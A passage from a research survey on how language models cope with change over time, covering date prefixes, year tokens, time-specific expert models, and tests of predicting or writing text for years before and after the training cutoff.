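| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange answers | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The models were much worse at predicting later versions of the manual for PyTorch, a programming library that first appeared in 2016, but no worse on later versions of the manual for NumPy, a library that dates from 2005 or 2006. Answers about mathematics were also no harder to predict when they came from after the cutoff.

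The gap is larger on web pages as a whole than on news sites, although one would expect news to change the most. This is probably partly because the mix of pages in the crawl changed, which affects the whole collection more than any single source. The web also contains product listings and software pages that go out of date quickly, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

For proper nouns on Wikipedia, the gap on later months was 0.072 in passages that had changed between copies of the site and 0.056 in passages that had not. The two figures may be so close because unchanged passages can still describe something from after the model's cutoff.

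Older studies had already found large differences between sources. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a masked model on tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every quarter with 4.2 million new ones. They scored it by hiding each token in turn and combining the probabilities it gave the hidden tokens into a measure similar to perplexity, where lower is better. On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, the version from early 2020 scored 5.14 and the fully updated version 4.46. More training text explains some of this improvement. Doubling the tweets from the third quarter of 2021, instead of adding newer ones, gave about 30% of the gain from the last quarterly update.

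Their examples show how closely such a model follows the latest text. For "I keep forgetting to bring a ___", the versions from the middle of 2020 ranked "mask" first, and the version from the end of that year ranked "bag" first again. Only the version from the last quarter of 2021 filled the blank in "Looking forward to watching ___ Game tonight!" with "Squid", a reference to the television series released that autumn.

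In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from different periods. As the gap between training and test text grew, the model's perplexity rose fastest on tweets and much more slowly on restaurant reviews. They also fine-tuned it on labelled examples for eight tasks. For each year between training and test, its score fell by 7.7 points (out of 100) for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet and by 0.26 points for guessing a reviewer's rating.

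The party task also shows why a falling task score is weak evidence about language modelling. A model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Training it on unlabelled 2020 tweets before fine-tuning raised the score only to 50.8, whereas fine-tuning on labelled 2020 tweets gave 78.0. The data had also shifted from more than two Republican tweets for each Democratic one in 2015 to the reverse in 2020. The main change was in the relation between tweets and parties. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) repeats these fine-tuning experiments with similar results, but *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* reports that some tasks show no deterioration.

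### Predicting a document without its date

The models in these experiments did not receive each document's date as an input, which limits what we can learn about extrapolation from their losses. In the earlier example, a word's frequency rises from 2 to 3 to 4 per thousand over three years. If each year supplies a third of the training text, a model with no clue to a document's date does best in training by predicting the word's average frequency, 3 per thousand. For the fourth year, that is below even the persistence forecast of 4 per thousand, although the training data contained the whole trend.

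Other words in the document give clues to its date, and a good model can use them to move its prediction towards 4. Training doesn't push it further, because none of the training documents comes from a fourth year. van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model's implied present, measured by verb tense, moves when developers change the mix of text between stages of training. A model trained on news up to 2017 would thus tend to treat an undated article from 2019 as if it came from about 2017, even if it had learned a great deal about how news changes from year to year.

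When Luu and colleagues kept only news articles that mention their year of publication, perplexity still rose with the time between the training and test text. But the year can appear anywhere in an article, and a model adapted to one period has little opportunity to learn how writing differs between years. Their result therefore does not show how a model would use a date given at the start of every document.

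Lazaridou and colleagues did include dates in one test, which had 438 questions such as who was prime minister of Canada on 8 June 2019. They tested models whose training text ended in different years from 2012 to 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower for models whose text ended longer before 2019. However, they had first fine-tuned every model on questions about 2011, which the training text already covered. This trained the models to recall office-holders but not to judge who might hold an office after their text ended. Accuracy also doesn't measure how certain a model is, so the test cannot show whether a model accounts for its information being out of date or treats 2019 like 2012.

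## Giving a model the date as an input

A model that receives the date of every training document does not have to infer it from the words, so it can learn how often a word occurs in each year instead of an average over all years. A date input might also shift the implied present that van Adrichem and colleagues measured in ordinary models. Researchers have supplied dates by putting them in words before the text, by adding special tokens, and by training a separate network for each period. They can check the results for years within the training range against real text from those years. If a model cannot distinguish 2012 from 2016 after training on both, it is very unlikely to predict text from 2031 correctly.

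### A year in front of the text

Dhingra and colleagues gave a model the date by putting a plain-text prefix, such as "year: 2014", before each input sentence. They started from T5, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text, and trained it further to fill in blanks in sentences from news articles. The blanks always covered names or dates, because filling them in takes knowledge of the world. The model learned P(y|x,t), the probability of the missing words y given the sentence x and the year t.

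The date prefix was meant to keep the model from averaging facts from different times. In some news articles, LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers, and in later ones he plays for the Lakers. Without dates, these articles conflict, so the model either splits its probability between the two teams or predicts the one that the training text mentions more often.

To measure this, Dhingra and colleagues built a test called TempLAMA from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose nine relations that change over time, such as a player's team, a person's employer and a country's head of government. They wrote one question for each year a fact was true, which gave 50,310 questions for 2010 to 2020. The answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The models trained on a small share of these questions to learn the format, but the test questions covered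 different people and organisations, so the models had to have learned the facts from the news or from T5's original training.

They compared three setups, trained on a million articles per year from 2010 to 2018. The Uniform model trained on all the years shuffled together, without dates. The Yearly setup had nine copies of T5, each trained on one year, and used the copy that matched the year of the question. The Temporal model was a single network trained on all the years with the prefix. The scores below are for 2010 to 2018 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

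| Setup | Parameters | Score on news blanks | Score on TempLAMA | Perplexity on news blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 737 million | 30.6 | 28.1 | 11.68 |
| Yearly | 6.6 billion | 33.4 | 28.5 | 13.62 |
| Temporal | 737 million | 32.1 | 29.6 | 11.33 |

The prefix added 1.5 points on both tests and lowered perplexity by 3%. The gain is modest, given that the Uniform model received no year with the questions and so had to give the same answer for every year. Most of the errors probably involved facts that neither model had learned.

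The Yearly setup filled the most news blanks correctly but had the worst perplexity, so it must have given very low probabilities to the right answers it missed. Each copy had trained on only a ninth as many different articles. A copy's answers also got worse quickly when Dhingra and colleagues tested it on other years, especially later ones.

The averaging showed up most clearly in short-lived facts. The Uniform model did better than the single-year copies on answers that stayed true for many years and worse on those that lasted less than five. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, it answered Theresa May, while the Temporal model answered David Cameron. For Marissa Mayer's employer in the same year, the Uniform model gave Yahoo and the Temporal model gave Google. Dhingra and colleagues took these examples from the questions that only the Temporal model got right, but the Uniform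 model's wrong answers were often the ones most prominent in the news over the whole period.

A model given the date must store more, because it needs a separate answer for each year. On TempLAMA, the prefix made almost no difference to the smallest T5 (20.5 with it and 20.7 without) but raised the score of the largest, with 11 billion parameters, from 28.4 to 30.5. (These averages include 2019 and 2020.) When Dhingra and colleagues later updated the models with news from 2019, the Uniform model became worse on the earlier years. The Temporal model, which has the prefix, hardly did as long as at least 40% of the new training examples came from those years.

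The prefix gives the year a text was published, which is not always the year its facts were true. For example, a 2016 article about the 2008 financial crisis is labeled 2016. The model therefore learns what people write in a given year. It needs this to produce a dated document, but it makes TempLAMA a somewhat indirect test.

### Year tokens that the model must also predict

Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, trained TempoBERT, a version of BERT, on sentences that each began with a special token for their time period. During training, they often hid this token, just as they hid ordinary words, and the model had to predict it from the rest of the sentence. TempoBERT thus learned both to fill in a missing word given a date and to date a sentence from its words.

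On New York Times sentences from 1981 to 2020, which averaged 22 tokens, TempoBERT chose the right decade out of four 52.7% of the time and the right year out of forty 9.2% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and 2.5%. A BERT model trained only to date sentences did slightly better, at 53.1% and 9.7%, so most single sentences probably contain few clues to their year. When the time token was not hidden during training, TempoBERT's accuracy on decades fell to 32.4%.

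Rosin and colleagues also used the predicted dates to find words whose meaning had changed. If the model can easily predict whether a sentence containing a word comes from the earlier or the later period, people have probably begun to use the word differently. For 97 words from an online forum about Liverpool Football Club, scores based on these predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with members' ratings of how much each word's meaning had changed, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. Neither test measures how much the date helps the model predict words.

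Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, applied the method to a much broader collection. Their model, TLM-1, has one token for each year from 1990 to 2019. They trained it on about 750 million words of American English from fiction, magazines, newspapers, academic writing, subtitles and speech. The collection also contained blogs and web pages, but these all came from 2012, so they left them out. There was too little text to train a model from scratch, so they started from Ettin, a masked model trained on text without dates. They gave the year more weight than in TempoBERT:

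total loss = 0.5 × loss on the year token + loss on the hidden words

By the end of training, TLM-1 identified 70% of hidden years and 54% of hidden words.

### Finding the right president for each year

The obvious way to use TLM-1 is to give it a year token and a sentence with a blank, then take the most likely word. For "President ___ made a speech today", that word is always "Obama", whatever the year token. Duderstadt and Helm suspect the cause is an imbalance in the training text or in what Ettin had already learned.

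They corrected the answer with Bayes' theorem. Let F be the word in the blank, C the rest of the sentence and T the year. The probability that the word is F and the year is T can be calculated in either order:

P(F|C;T) × P(T|C) = P(T|F;C) × P(F|C)

Dividing both sides by P(T|C) gives the rule:

P(F|C;T) = P(T|F;C) × P(F|C) / P(T|C)

Each term on the right comes from a separate query to the model. For P(T|F;C), they put a name into the sentence, hide the year token and read off the probability of the year. For P(T|C), they hide both the name and the year. P(F|C) is the probability of the name when the year is unknown. This term introduces the bias towards Obama, so they replace it with equal probabilities for a few of the most likely words (four in this case) and zero for all others.

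The table shows a worked example for 1995 with invented probabilities. P(T|C) is the same for all four names, so it does not affect their shares.

| Name | P(F\|C) | P(1995\|F;C) | Share with the model's P(F\|C) | Share with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.90 | 0.004 | 47% | 3% |
| Clinton | 0.03 | 0.100 | 39% | 78% |
| Bush | 0.05 | 0.020 | 13% | 16% |
| Trump | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1% | 3% |

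A sentence about President Clinton is 25 times as likely to be from 1995 as one about President Obama, but the model gives Obama 30 times Clinton's probability overall, so Obama still comes out as more likely for 1995. Giving both presidents the same starting probability leaves only the evidence about the year. Duderstadt and Helm recovered each president's term when they applied the corrected query to the real model.

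If a model's predictions were fully consistent, both sides of the rule would be equal, and Bayes' theorem alone would change nothing. The improvement comes from removing the bias in P(F|C). TLM-1 had therefore learned which president belongs to which year, although this was not evident from its direct answers. One reason may be that training hid the year token 90% of the time, so the model was rarely trained to predict words from a visible year. Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that hiding it less often would improve the direct answers but make the model worse at dating text.

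A poor direct answer therefore does not prove that a model lacks knowledge of a period. However, a model uses its direct predictions when it writes a document, and TLM-1's would put Obama in a document dated 1995. The corrected query works for one blank and a short list of candidates. It also discards real differences in how common words are, so the shares are not calibrated probabilities.

The same query can trace gradual trends. For "I am generally ___ about the future", the shares of "happy", "good" and "comfortable" fell between 1990 and 2019, while those of "concerned" and "cautious" rose. For "The United States is a ___ country", the model's predictions shifted from "rich" towards "powerful". Duderstadt and Helm considered 25 words for the first sentence and showed the five most strongly correlated with time, so some of these trends could be due to chance. They also warn that the trends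 describe this collection of texts and may not hold for the population.

### The order of the years

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Duderstadt and Helm gave all thirty year tokens the same embedding at the start. Training treated the years as unrelated categories, with nothing to indicate that 1994 comes between 1993 and 1995. After training, the embeddings nevertheless lay along a curve in roughly chronological order.

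To test this, they reduced each embedding to a single position along the curve and compared the order of the positions with the order of the years. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means a perfect match. Only four or five of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty years were in the wrong order.

They conjecture that one could fit a line through the curve, extend it past 2019 and use the new points as tokens for future years. They did not test this. The order of the embeddings is weak evidence that it would work, because neighbouring years share many words and subjects, which is enough to place their tokens close together. The network was also never trained on points beyond the end of the curve.

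The method is hard to transfer to models that write from left to right. If the year token comes first, such a model cannot use the later words to fill it in. If the token comes last, the model cannot use the date to predict the words before it. A left-to-right model with a date prefix can still date a text by comparing the text's loss under each possible date.

A model can also receive the date as a number. *ChronoState* (2026) describes earlier work by Cao and Wang, who compared dates written in ordinary language with dates converted into continuous vectors. If each year has its own token, there is no way to ask about a year without one, such as 2031. A written date or a number can take any value, but the model may not respond sensibly to one it has never received.

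### Separate networks for separate periods

A model can ignore a prefix, but it cannot ignore the date if the date decides which network makes the prediction. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models from scratch, each on two years of web text between 2013 and 2024. They call these models experts. For a question about 2018, only the three experts trained on text collected up to 2018 take part. The system then averages their predictions:

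P(next token) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

The weights w add up to 1. They can all be equal, or another small network can choose them for each input.

Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change, such as who held a position in a given year. Some wrong options were correct for an earlier or later year. The best versions scored about 3% higher than larger models that received the year in the prompt. Excluding the later experts also guarantees that no later text influences an answer, because a web page can't be collected before it is written.

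The disadvantage is that each expert trains on only part of the text. On eight general tests, the best mixtures had an average accuracy of 0.496, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all of it. The experts also learn nothing about how one period leads to the next. The system would use all six experts for a question about 2031, just as it would for 2024, so it makes a persistence forecast by design. Dhingra and colleagues' Yearly setup does the same, because it uses the 2018 copy for every later year.

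In her master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, Dvorkina (2025) compared prefixes and experts on the same texts. She further trained versions of OLMo, an open model with one billion parameters, on British and Irish writing from 1710 to 1920, changing only how they received the date. She tested them with the correct date and with a wrong one.

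| Date supplied with each passage | Test perplexity with correct date | With wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52 | |
| Special token for a 70-year period | 17.53 | 17.63 |
| Sentence naming the period | 17.54 | 17.54 |
| Sentence naming the exact year | 17.54 | 17.54 |
| Exact year alone | 17.55 | 17.57 |

Even an ideal model would have gained almost nothing in the first column of results, so those results don't show that the method failed. Knowing which of three periods a text comes from saves at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, over the whole text, because a good model can soon infer the period from the words. For a 2,000-token passage, this would lower the perplexity from 17.52 to 17.51. Knowing the exact year, out of 210 possible years, would save at most 7.7 bits and lower the perplexity to 17.47.

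The results with wrong dates are more informative. A model that relied on the date would predict an 1890 novel badly if the prefix placed it in the 1750s. Dvorkina also trained a separate expert for each period, and these show how large the effect could have been. On texts from 1850 to 1920, the expert for that period had a perplexity of 16.7, and the expert for 1710 to 1780 had 20.4. A wrong prefix raised perplexity by 0.1 at most, so the models had learned to ignore the date almost completely. The date may have helped little during training, because the models' perplexity on the training texts was only about 3.9, which suggests that they had partly memorized the books.

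The experts lowered test perplexity by about 3% compared with the undated model. A mixture of three experts trained without dates, weighted by a small network that estimates the period from the passage, had a perplexity of 16.97. Using only the expert for the passage's true period gave 17.00, so the gain does not come merely from combining three networks. The lowest perplexity, 16.90, came from experts that also received the exact year in a sentence, again using only the expert for the true period.

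### When a prefix helps and when it harms

These results fit a more general pattern, which Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used an artificial language in which they knew exactly what each label revealed. They generated each sequence with one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. In half of the training examples, labels before the sequence revealed some or all of these choices.

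Models trained with labels had a much lower loss when the test also included labels. Without labels in the test, their loss was about the same as that of models trained without any. In a more specific test, Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a sequence without labels and measured how often it finished the sequence grammatically. Models trained with labels did so less often than models trained without them.

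| Length of the beginning | Trained without labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 10 tokens | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 25 tokens | 0.82 | 0.83 |

They explain this by splitting the prediction in two. Let x be the text so far, y its continuation and j the label:

P(y|x) = sum over all labels j of P(j|x) × P(y|x,j)

A model trained without labels has to infer the hidden category and learn what follows from it. Labels make the second task easier because they identify the category, but they give the model less training in the first. If the category is the year, a model trained with dates should predict well when it receives the date and may do badly on a short undated text. On a long text, the words reveal the year, so the date prefix hardly matters. This helps to explain why Dhingra and colleagues saw a gain and Dvorkina did not, since a single news sentence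 with a missing name gives few clues to its year and a long passage gives many.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed attaching both a date and a web address to every training document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the web address. They put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained in the usual way. Training in the usual way took 50% more text to reach the same score. Perplexity did not improve (13.3 with the addresses and 13.2 without). Keeping the addresses until the end of training harmed the model when it later worked without them.

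After this training, even invented addresses could steer the model. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each test, such as "factquizmaster.com", and the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses barely affected the ordinary model. A prefix can therefore have an effect even if it never occurred in training, which is somewhat encouraging for future dates. But "factquizmaster" consists of familiar words that describe the content, unlike the digits of 2031, which don't describe what happens that year. Gao and colleagues also ran tests with codes in place of the addresses, and concluded that the prefix mainly helps by grouping documents from the same source. If a year prefix works only in this way, a future year would refer to a group that has no training documents.

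### Writing as of a past date

Most people who want a current model to write text from a particular date state that date in the prompt. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for English texts from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions are based on 187 historical sources, most of them little known. Each question comes with a description of the text the model should imitate. One asks about the politician Thomas Macaulay's role in Indian education, as discussed in a 1922 history by an Indian nationalist physician.

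They scored the content and the style of the answers separately. For the hardest questions, another language model compared each answer with the real historical passage and with several weaker alternatives. They adjusted the scale so that real passages score 90 on average. For style, they trained a model to estimate when a passage was written and checked whether its estimates were as close to the stated date for the answers as for real passages. A second trained model judged whether an answer resembled human writing of the time.

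| Model | Content of written passages | Match with stated date | Average error in years | Resemblance to human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, trained further on historical text | 53.8 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

All scores except the error in years run from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's answers seemed 79 years too modern on average, while those of GPT-6-Astra, released in 2026, were four years off. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average, but the match with the stated date reflects the whole spread of errors. GPT-6-Astra did almost as well on that score as genuine text. Current models can therefore adjust their style to a date in the prompt, which models from 2024 mostly failed to do.

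The models are less good at writing what a particular person would have written. Underwood and colleagues found that the answers exaggerate whatever now seems old-fashioned about the period. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are too pious. The models can often detect these faults. When they had to choose between one of their own poor answers and the real passage, they picked the real one in 71% to 84% of cases.

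In one experiment, GPT-5.4 was given questions that were each paired with a description from a different question. Its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the description guides its answers. But the description includes the author's background and the kind of text as well as the date, and the experiment does not show how much of the drop was due to the date.

Underwood and colleagues also measured the probabilities that open models assign to the real historical answers and to wrong alternatives. Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 72 billion parameters, preferred the real answer in only 10.8% of questions that asked for a missing phrase or sentence, which is worse than guessing. Many of the wrong answers were in modern English, and the model gave these higher probabilities even though the question stated an old date. Talkie, a much smaller model trained only on historical text,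 preferred the real answer in 39.5% of these questions. A model may be able to write a convincing passage for a given date after some reasoning, yet still assign higher probabilities to present-day text. The GPT models in the table were not given this test, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

A model's success with past dates is also only limited evidence that it will succeed with future ones. When a model writes as if it were 1884, it can draw on texts from that year and on what historians and novelists have since written about the period. It has neither kind of text for dates after its training cutoff.

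## What date-conditioned models predict for years they never saw

To have a time-aware model generate a document from 2031, a user has to enter a date that did not precede any document in its training data. How the model can use that date depends first on how its designers encoded dates.

Yearly experts cannot use a year they were not trained on, and Dhingra and colleagues' experts give the same answers for 2019 and 2029. TLM-1 has no token for any year after 2019, and Duderstadt and Helm have not tested their idea for making new ones. A model that takes the year as text can accept any year. The tokenizer of OLMo2, a later version of the open model OLMo, splits "2002" into "200" and "2", and would presumably split "2031" into "203" and "1". Both pieces appear in other numbers in the model's training data. That data probably also includes mentions of 2031 in pension plans and climate targets,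 but no news from that year.

Language models can place unfamiliar years on a timeline, at least roughly. van Adrichem and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 model prompts of the form "In [year], there", with years from 1000 to 4000. In the middle layers, they found a single number, computed from the model's internal values, that controls the tense of the next verb. Copying this number from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another changed the tense to match the first year, while copying a number computed in a random way did not. In the early layers, the swap also worked with numbers from arithmetic problems, such as the 1066 in "50 * 2 + 1066 is", so the model seems to rely partly on its general handling of four-digit numbers. It can therefore treat 3500 as a future year without having trained on text from that year. But this number only separates past years from future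 ones, and a forecast for 2031 should differ from one for 2050.

A network may treat an unseen year like the last year in its training data, which amounts to a persistence forecast, or it may continue the changes it learned across earlier years. Its predictions may also all become less certain, because the input is unlike any in its training.

### News from 2019 and 2020

Dhingra and colleagues trained their models on news from 2010 to 2018 and also tested them on news from 2019 and 2020. For the Temporal model, they prefixed each test sentence with its true year. The perplexities below cover only the hidden names and dates, so they are not comparable with perplexities for running text.

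| Setup | Perplexity, 2010–2018 | Perplexity, 2019–2020 | Score on news blanks, 2019–2020 | Score on TempLAMA, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no dates) | 11.68 | 14.37 | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| Yearly (2018 copy for later years) | 13.62 | 23.30 | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| Temporal (year prefix) | 11.33 | 13.58 | 29.5 | 22.2 |

From the training years to the later ones, perplexity rose by 20% with the date prefix, 23% without it and 71% for the yearly copies. The prefix lowered perplexity by 3% on the training years and by 5.5% on the later ones, so the date helped more on years outside the training range.

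The Temporal model could have gained this much without forecasting anything. The Uniform model spreads its probability over the office-holders and teams of nine years. If the Temporal model treats "year: 2019" much like "year: 2018", it will favour the most recent office-holders and teams. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the Uniform model answered Janet Yellen, and the Temporal model answered Jerome Powell, who had taken over in 2018. Dhingra and colleagues examined the TempLAMA answers more closely and found that no model predicted the facts that changed after the training period. The date only helped the Temporal model keep facts that had stayed the same.

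The 2018 copy, which can only make a persistence forecast (that facts stay as they were in 2018), scored just 0.4 points below the Temporal model on TempLAMA. The gap was larger on the fill-in-the-blank news sentences, but the copy had trained on only a ninth as many articles. Dhingra and colleagues do not report the Temporal model's score on the same sentences with "year: 2018" in front, so all of the date's benefit on later news could come from persistence.

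Some of the date-conditioned model's advantage could also come from copying the year from the date prefix. About 2% of the sentences in the news collection mention the year the article was published. When the missing word is "2019", the prefix already contains the answer, whereas a model without dates has no prefix to copy from and was trained on few articles from that year.

The failure on changed facts is weaker evidence against extrapolation than it may seem. The TempLAMA score counts only the model's top answer, and a calibrated forecaster's top answer would also usually be the incumbent.

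The models had also seen some text from the test period, because all three setups started from the original T5, which had trained on web text from April 2019. This seems to explain one of Dhingra and colleagues' examples, in which the Temporal model correctly predicted that Nigel Farage was a member of the Brexit Party in 2019. The party launched early that year, and the news articles end too soon to report his move, but the web text does not. Since all the setups share this leak, it affects the comparison between them less than it affects each model's score.

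Dhingra and colleagues also tried starting the training news in 2004 instead of 2010. Scores on later news fell from 29.5 to 28.8 for the Temporal model and from 27.8 to 27.4 for the Uniform model. Dhingra and colleagues think that a model of this size has trouble storing the facts of so many years. The amount of training also stayed the same, so each year got less of it. These effects could have hidden a small benefit from learning long-run trends over the six extra years.

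### Confidence about more distant years

A model that cannot name the next office-holder might still predict that the current one is less likely to be in office with each passing year. Dhingra and colleagues ran two tests of this.

Dhingra and colleagues took the TempLAMA questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the stated year to each year from 2019 to 2029, and recorded how much probability the model still gave to the 2018 answer. They compared questions whose answer stayed the same from 2010 to 2020 with questions whose answer had changed. Every model gave the 2018 answer less probability as the year got later, and for the Temporal model this probability fell faster when the fact had changed before. They think this fits the intuition that such facts are likely to change again.

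A simpler process could produce the same result if the network responds to an unfamiliar year with a blend of its responses to the years it knows. The blend would move some probability back to the former club of a footballer who changed clubs in 2015, but would change nothing for a player who stayed at one club throughout. Confidence would then fall faster for the first player even though the model isn't predicting a new transfer. Checking whether the lost probability goes to former answers or to new ones would distinguish the two explanations, but Dhingra and colleagues tracked only the 2018 answer. They also did not compare the fall in confidence with how often such facts really change, which a strict test of calibration requires.

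The second test is the one with the Space Needle and the NBA All-Star Game. Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 statements about the future with a blank for a place, which was always one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries. With a fixed list of possible answers, they could calculate the entropy of a model's prediction. They sorted the statements by how often the answer changes:

| How often the answer changes | Examples |
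|---|---|
| Often | The city of the next Super Bowl, the country of the Tour de France winner |
| Rarely | The city of Tesla's headquarters, the country the Pope comes from |
| Never | The city of the White House, the country of the Eiffel Tower |

A version of T5 without the additional news training had the same low entropy for every kind of statement and every year. Since it also did badly on 2019 and 2020, Dhingra and colleagues call it "confidently incorrect". The Uniform and Temporal models both became less certain for later years, and were most uncertain about statements whose answers change often and least uncertain about those whose answers never change. The Temporal model's entropy stayed almost level up to 2022 for statements whose answers change rarely or never, then began to rise for these too.

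The Eiffel Tower's location is no more likely to change in 2027 than in 2021, so at least part of the model's growing uncertainty beyond about four years must come from the unfamiliar date. Someone using this model for 2029 could not tell from its entropy which facts it predicted would change.

Dhingra and colleagues point out that their 86 hand-picked statements are a small and probably biased sample, and that entropy combines the uncertainty in a question with the model's own lack of confidence. High entropy on statements about frequent changes can also mean that the model did not learn an announced plan. Organizers often choose host cities years in advance, for example, so a model that had retained the news of 2018 should have been fairly sure where the next few Super Bowls would be held.

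### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

T5 is a small model by current standards, and its developers trained it on dated examples. People who ask a chatbot for a page from 2031 only put the date in their instructions. The experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues is closer to this situation. In it, the stated year changed the year a model gave in 94.6% of cases but changed its verb tenses in only 1.7%.

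Both figures come from one OLMo2 model with a billion parameters. van Adrichem and colleagues had trained it with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text, that gave the current year as 2023. They then put each year from 1900 to 2250 into that prompt. In the verb test, the year implied by the model's verbs always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the six or so successes must all have been for target years in that range. Near misses therefore don't explain the low figure, although the test required an exact match and would have counted a model that moved to 2040 when told it was 2041 as a failure.

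Several larger models did better. In the table, a match means that the year was exactly right, again out of 351 target years.

| Model | Stated year matches | Year implied by verbs matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
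| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot reliably move the tenses, and they find no steady improvement with size. Still, the largest Qwen model moved its tenses to exactly the right year for more than half of the targets. The leading commercial models were not part of the test, and the figure of 1.7% is a poor guide to what they would do.

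Suppose a model writes an article dated March 2041 that mentions floods in 2035. The article should say "In 2035 there were floods", but a model whose verbs imply that the present is 2024 would be more likely to write "In 2035 there will be floods", which contradicts the article's date. Such mistakes can occur only where the text refers to a time between the model's implied present and the stated date. Most sentences in a news report are like "The minister resigned on Tuesday", where the same tense is correct whatever the year.

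The verb test also uses a single short sentence. In a longer document, a few opening sentences that treat 2035 as past would make the past tense more likely in the rest. The result gives a reason to expect contradictions in dated documents, but it does not measure how many there would be. It also does not show whether names, subjects and vocabulary change with the date. The 94.6% figure is not evidence that they do, because a model can repeat a number from its instructions without changing anything else.

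Further training on text with shifted years worked better for the future than for the past. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years so that the present became 2029, 2041 or 2058, the model's verbs implied a present year of 2029, 2040 and 2050. The verbs implied 2020 for all four target years between 1988 and 2017, and 2022 for a target of 2223. This is probably because the original training text has many sentences that treat 2005 as past, but few about 2035 for the new training to override. Van Adrichem and colleagues also edited the network's weights directly, which brought the year implied by the verbs to within six years of all eight targets. The edited models still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023.

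Another of their tests suggests that a persistence forecast may start from an old state of the world. They asked two OLMo2 models with data up to 2023 about 18 facts that change periodically, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave an up-to-date answer in 4% of cases and one that was once correct but out of date in 81%. After instruction training, they gave an up-to-date answer in 25% of cases and declined to answer in 54%. Such a model could therefore write a page dated 2031 that names the office-holders of 2015.

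### Changes that have nothing to do with time

A change in a model's output when the date changes may not be a response to the later time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then asked them questions that do not depend on the date, including mathematics problems and programming tasks. Switching between two dates in the 2024 to 2026 range changed the wording of 38% to 81% of the answers, depending on the model. Typically, the answers to 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy moved by only about 2 points because most of the switches cancelled out.

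Moving the date by one day switched the result on 4.3% of the questions, and changing the number of questions processed at once switched it on 4.2%. Most of the effect of a nearby date is therefore noise. A tiny disturbance tips a close choice between two words, which changes all the text that follows. A study of pages dated 2031 should include pages dated a day apart to measure this noise.

Dates far from the present can have a larger effect. Zahran and colleagues used a search program to find the dates, from any year, that would change a model's output the most. With a date in 3846, one Llama model from Meta lost 36.5 points on multiple-choice questions. A smaller Llama model lost about 20 points on instruction-following with a date in 1963. Both models lost points mostly because they refused to answer. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. If a model refuses to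 write a page for a distant year, or writes an evasive one, the cause may be a habit from instruction training, and the response would then be little evidence of what the model has learned about change over time.

### Comparing generated news with real news

The most direct test would be to give a large model a date after its cutoff, have it write documents for that date, and compare them with real documents from that date. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with whole documents. Underwood and colleagues made a similar comparison for past dates. Even Talkie, the model trained only on historical text, had an average dating error of 30.2 years. After instruction training, its average error was 12.6 years.

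Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, came closest, with short news items. They gave each of eight models a theme, such as business or foreign affairs, and a month between August 2024 and February 2025, and had it invent matching news. After removing near-duplicates, they kept 40 items per model and month. A small encoder network turned each item into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A program then recorded the item's similarity to the closest real *New York Times* article from that month, where 100% would mean that the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The table gives the averages for five of the models.

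| Model | Average similarity | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
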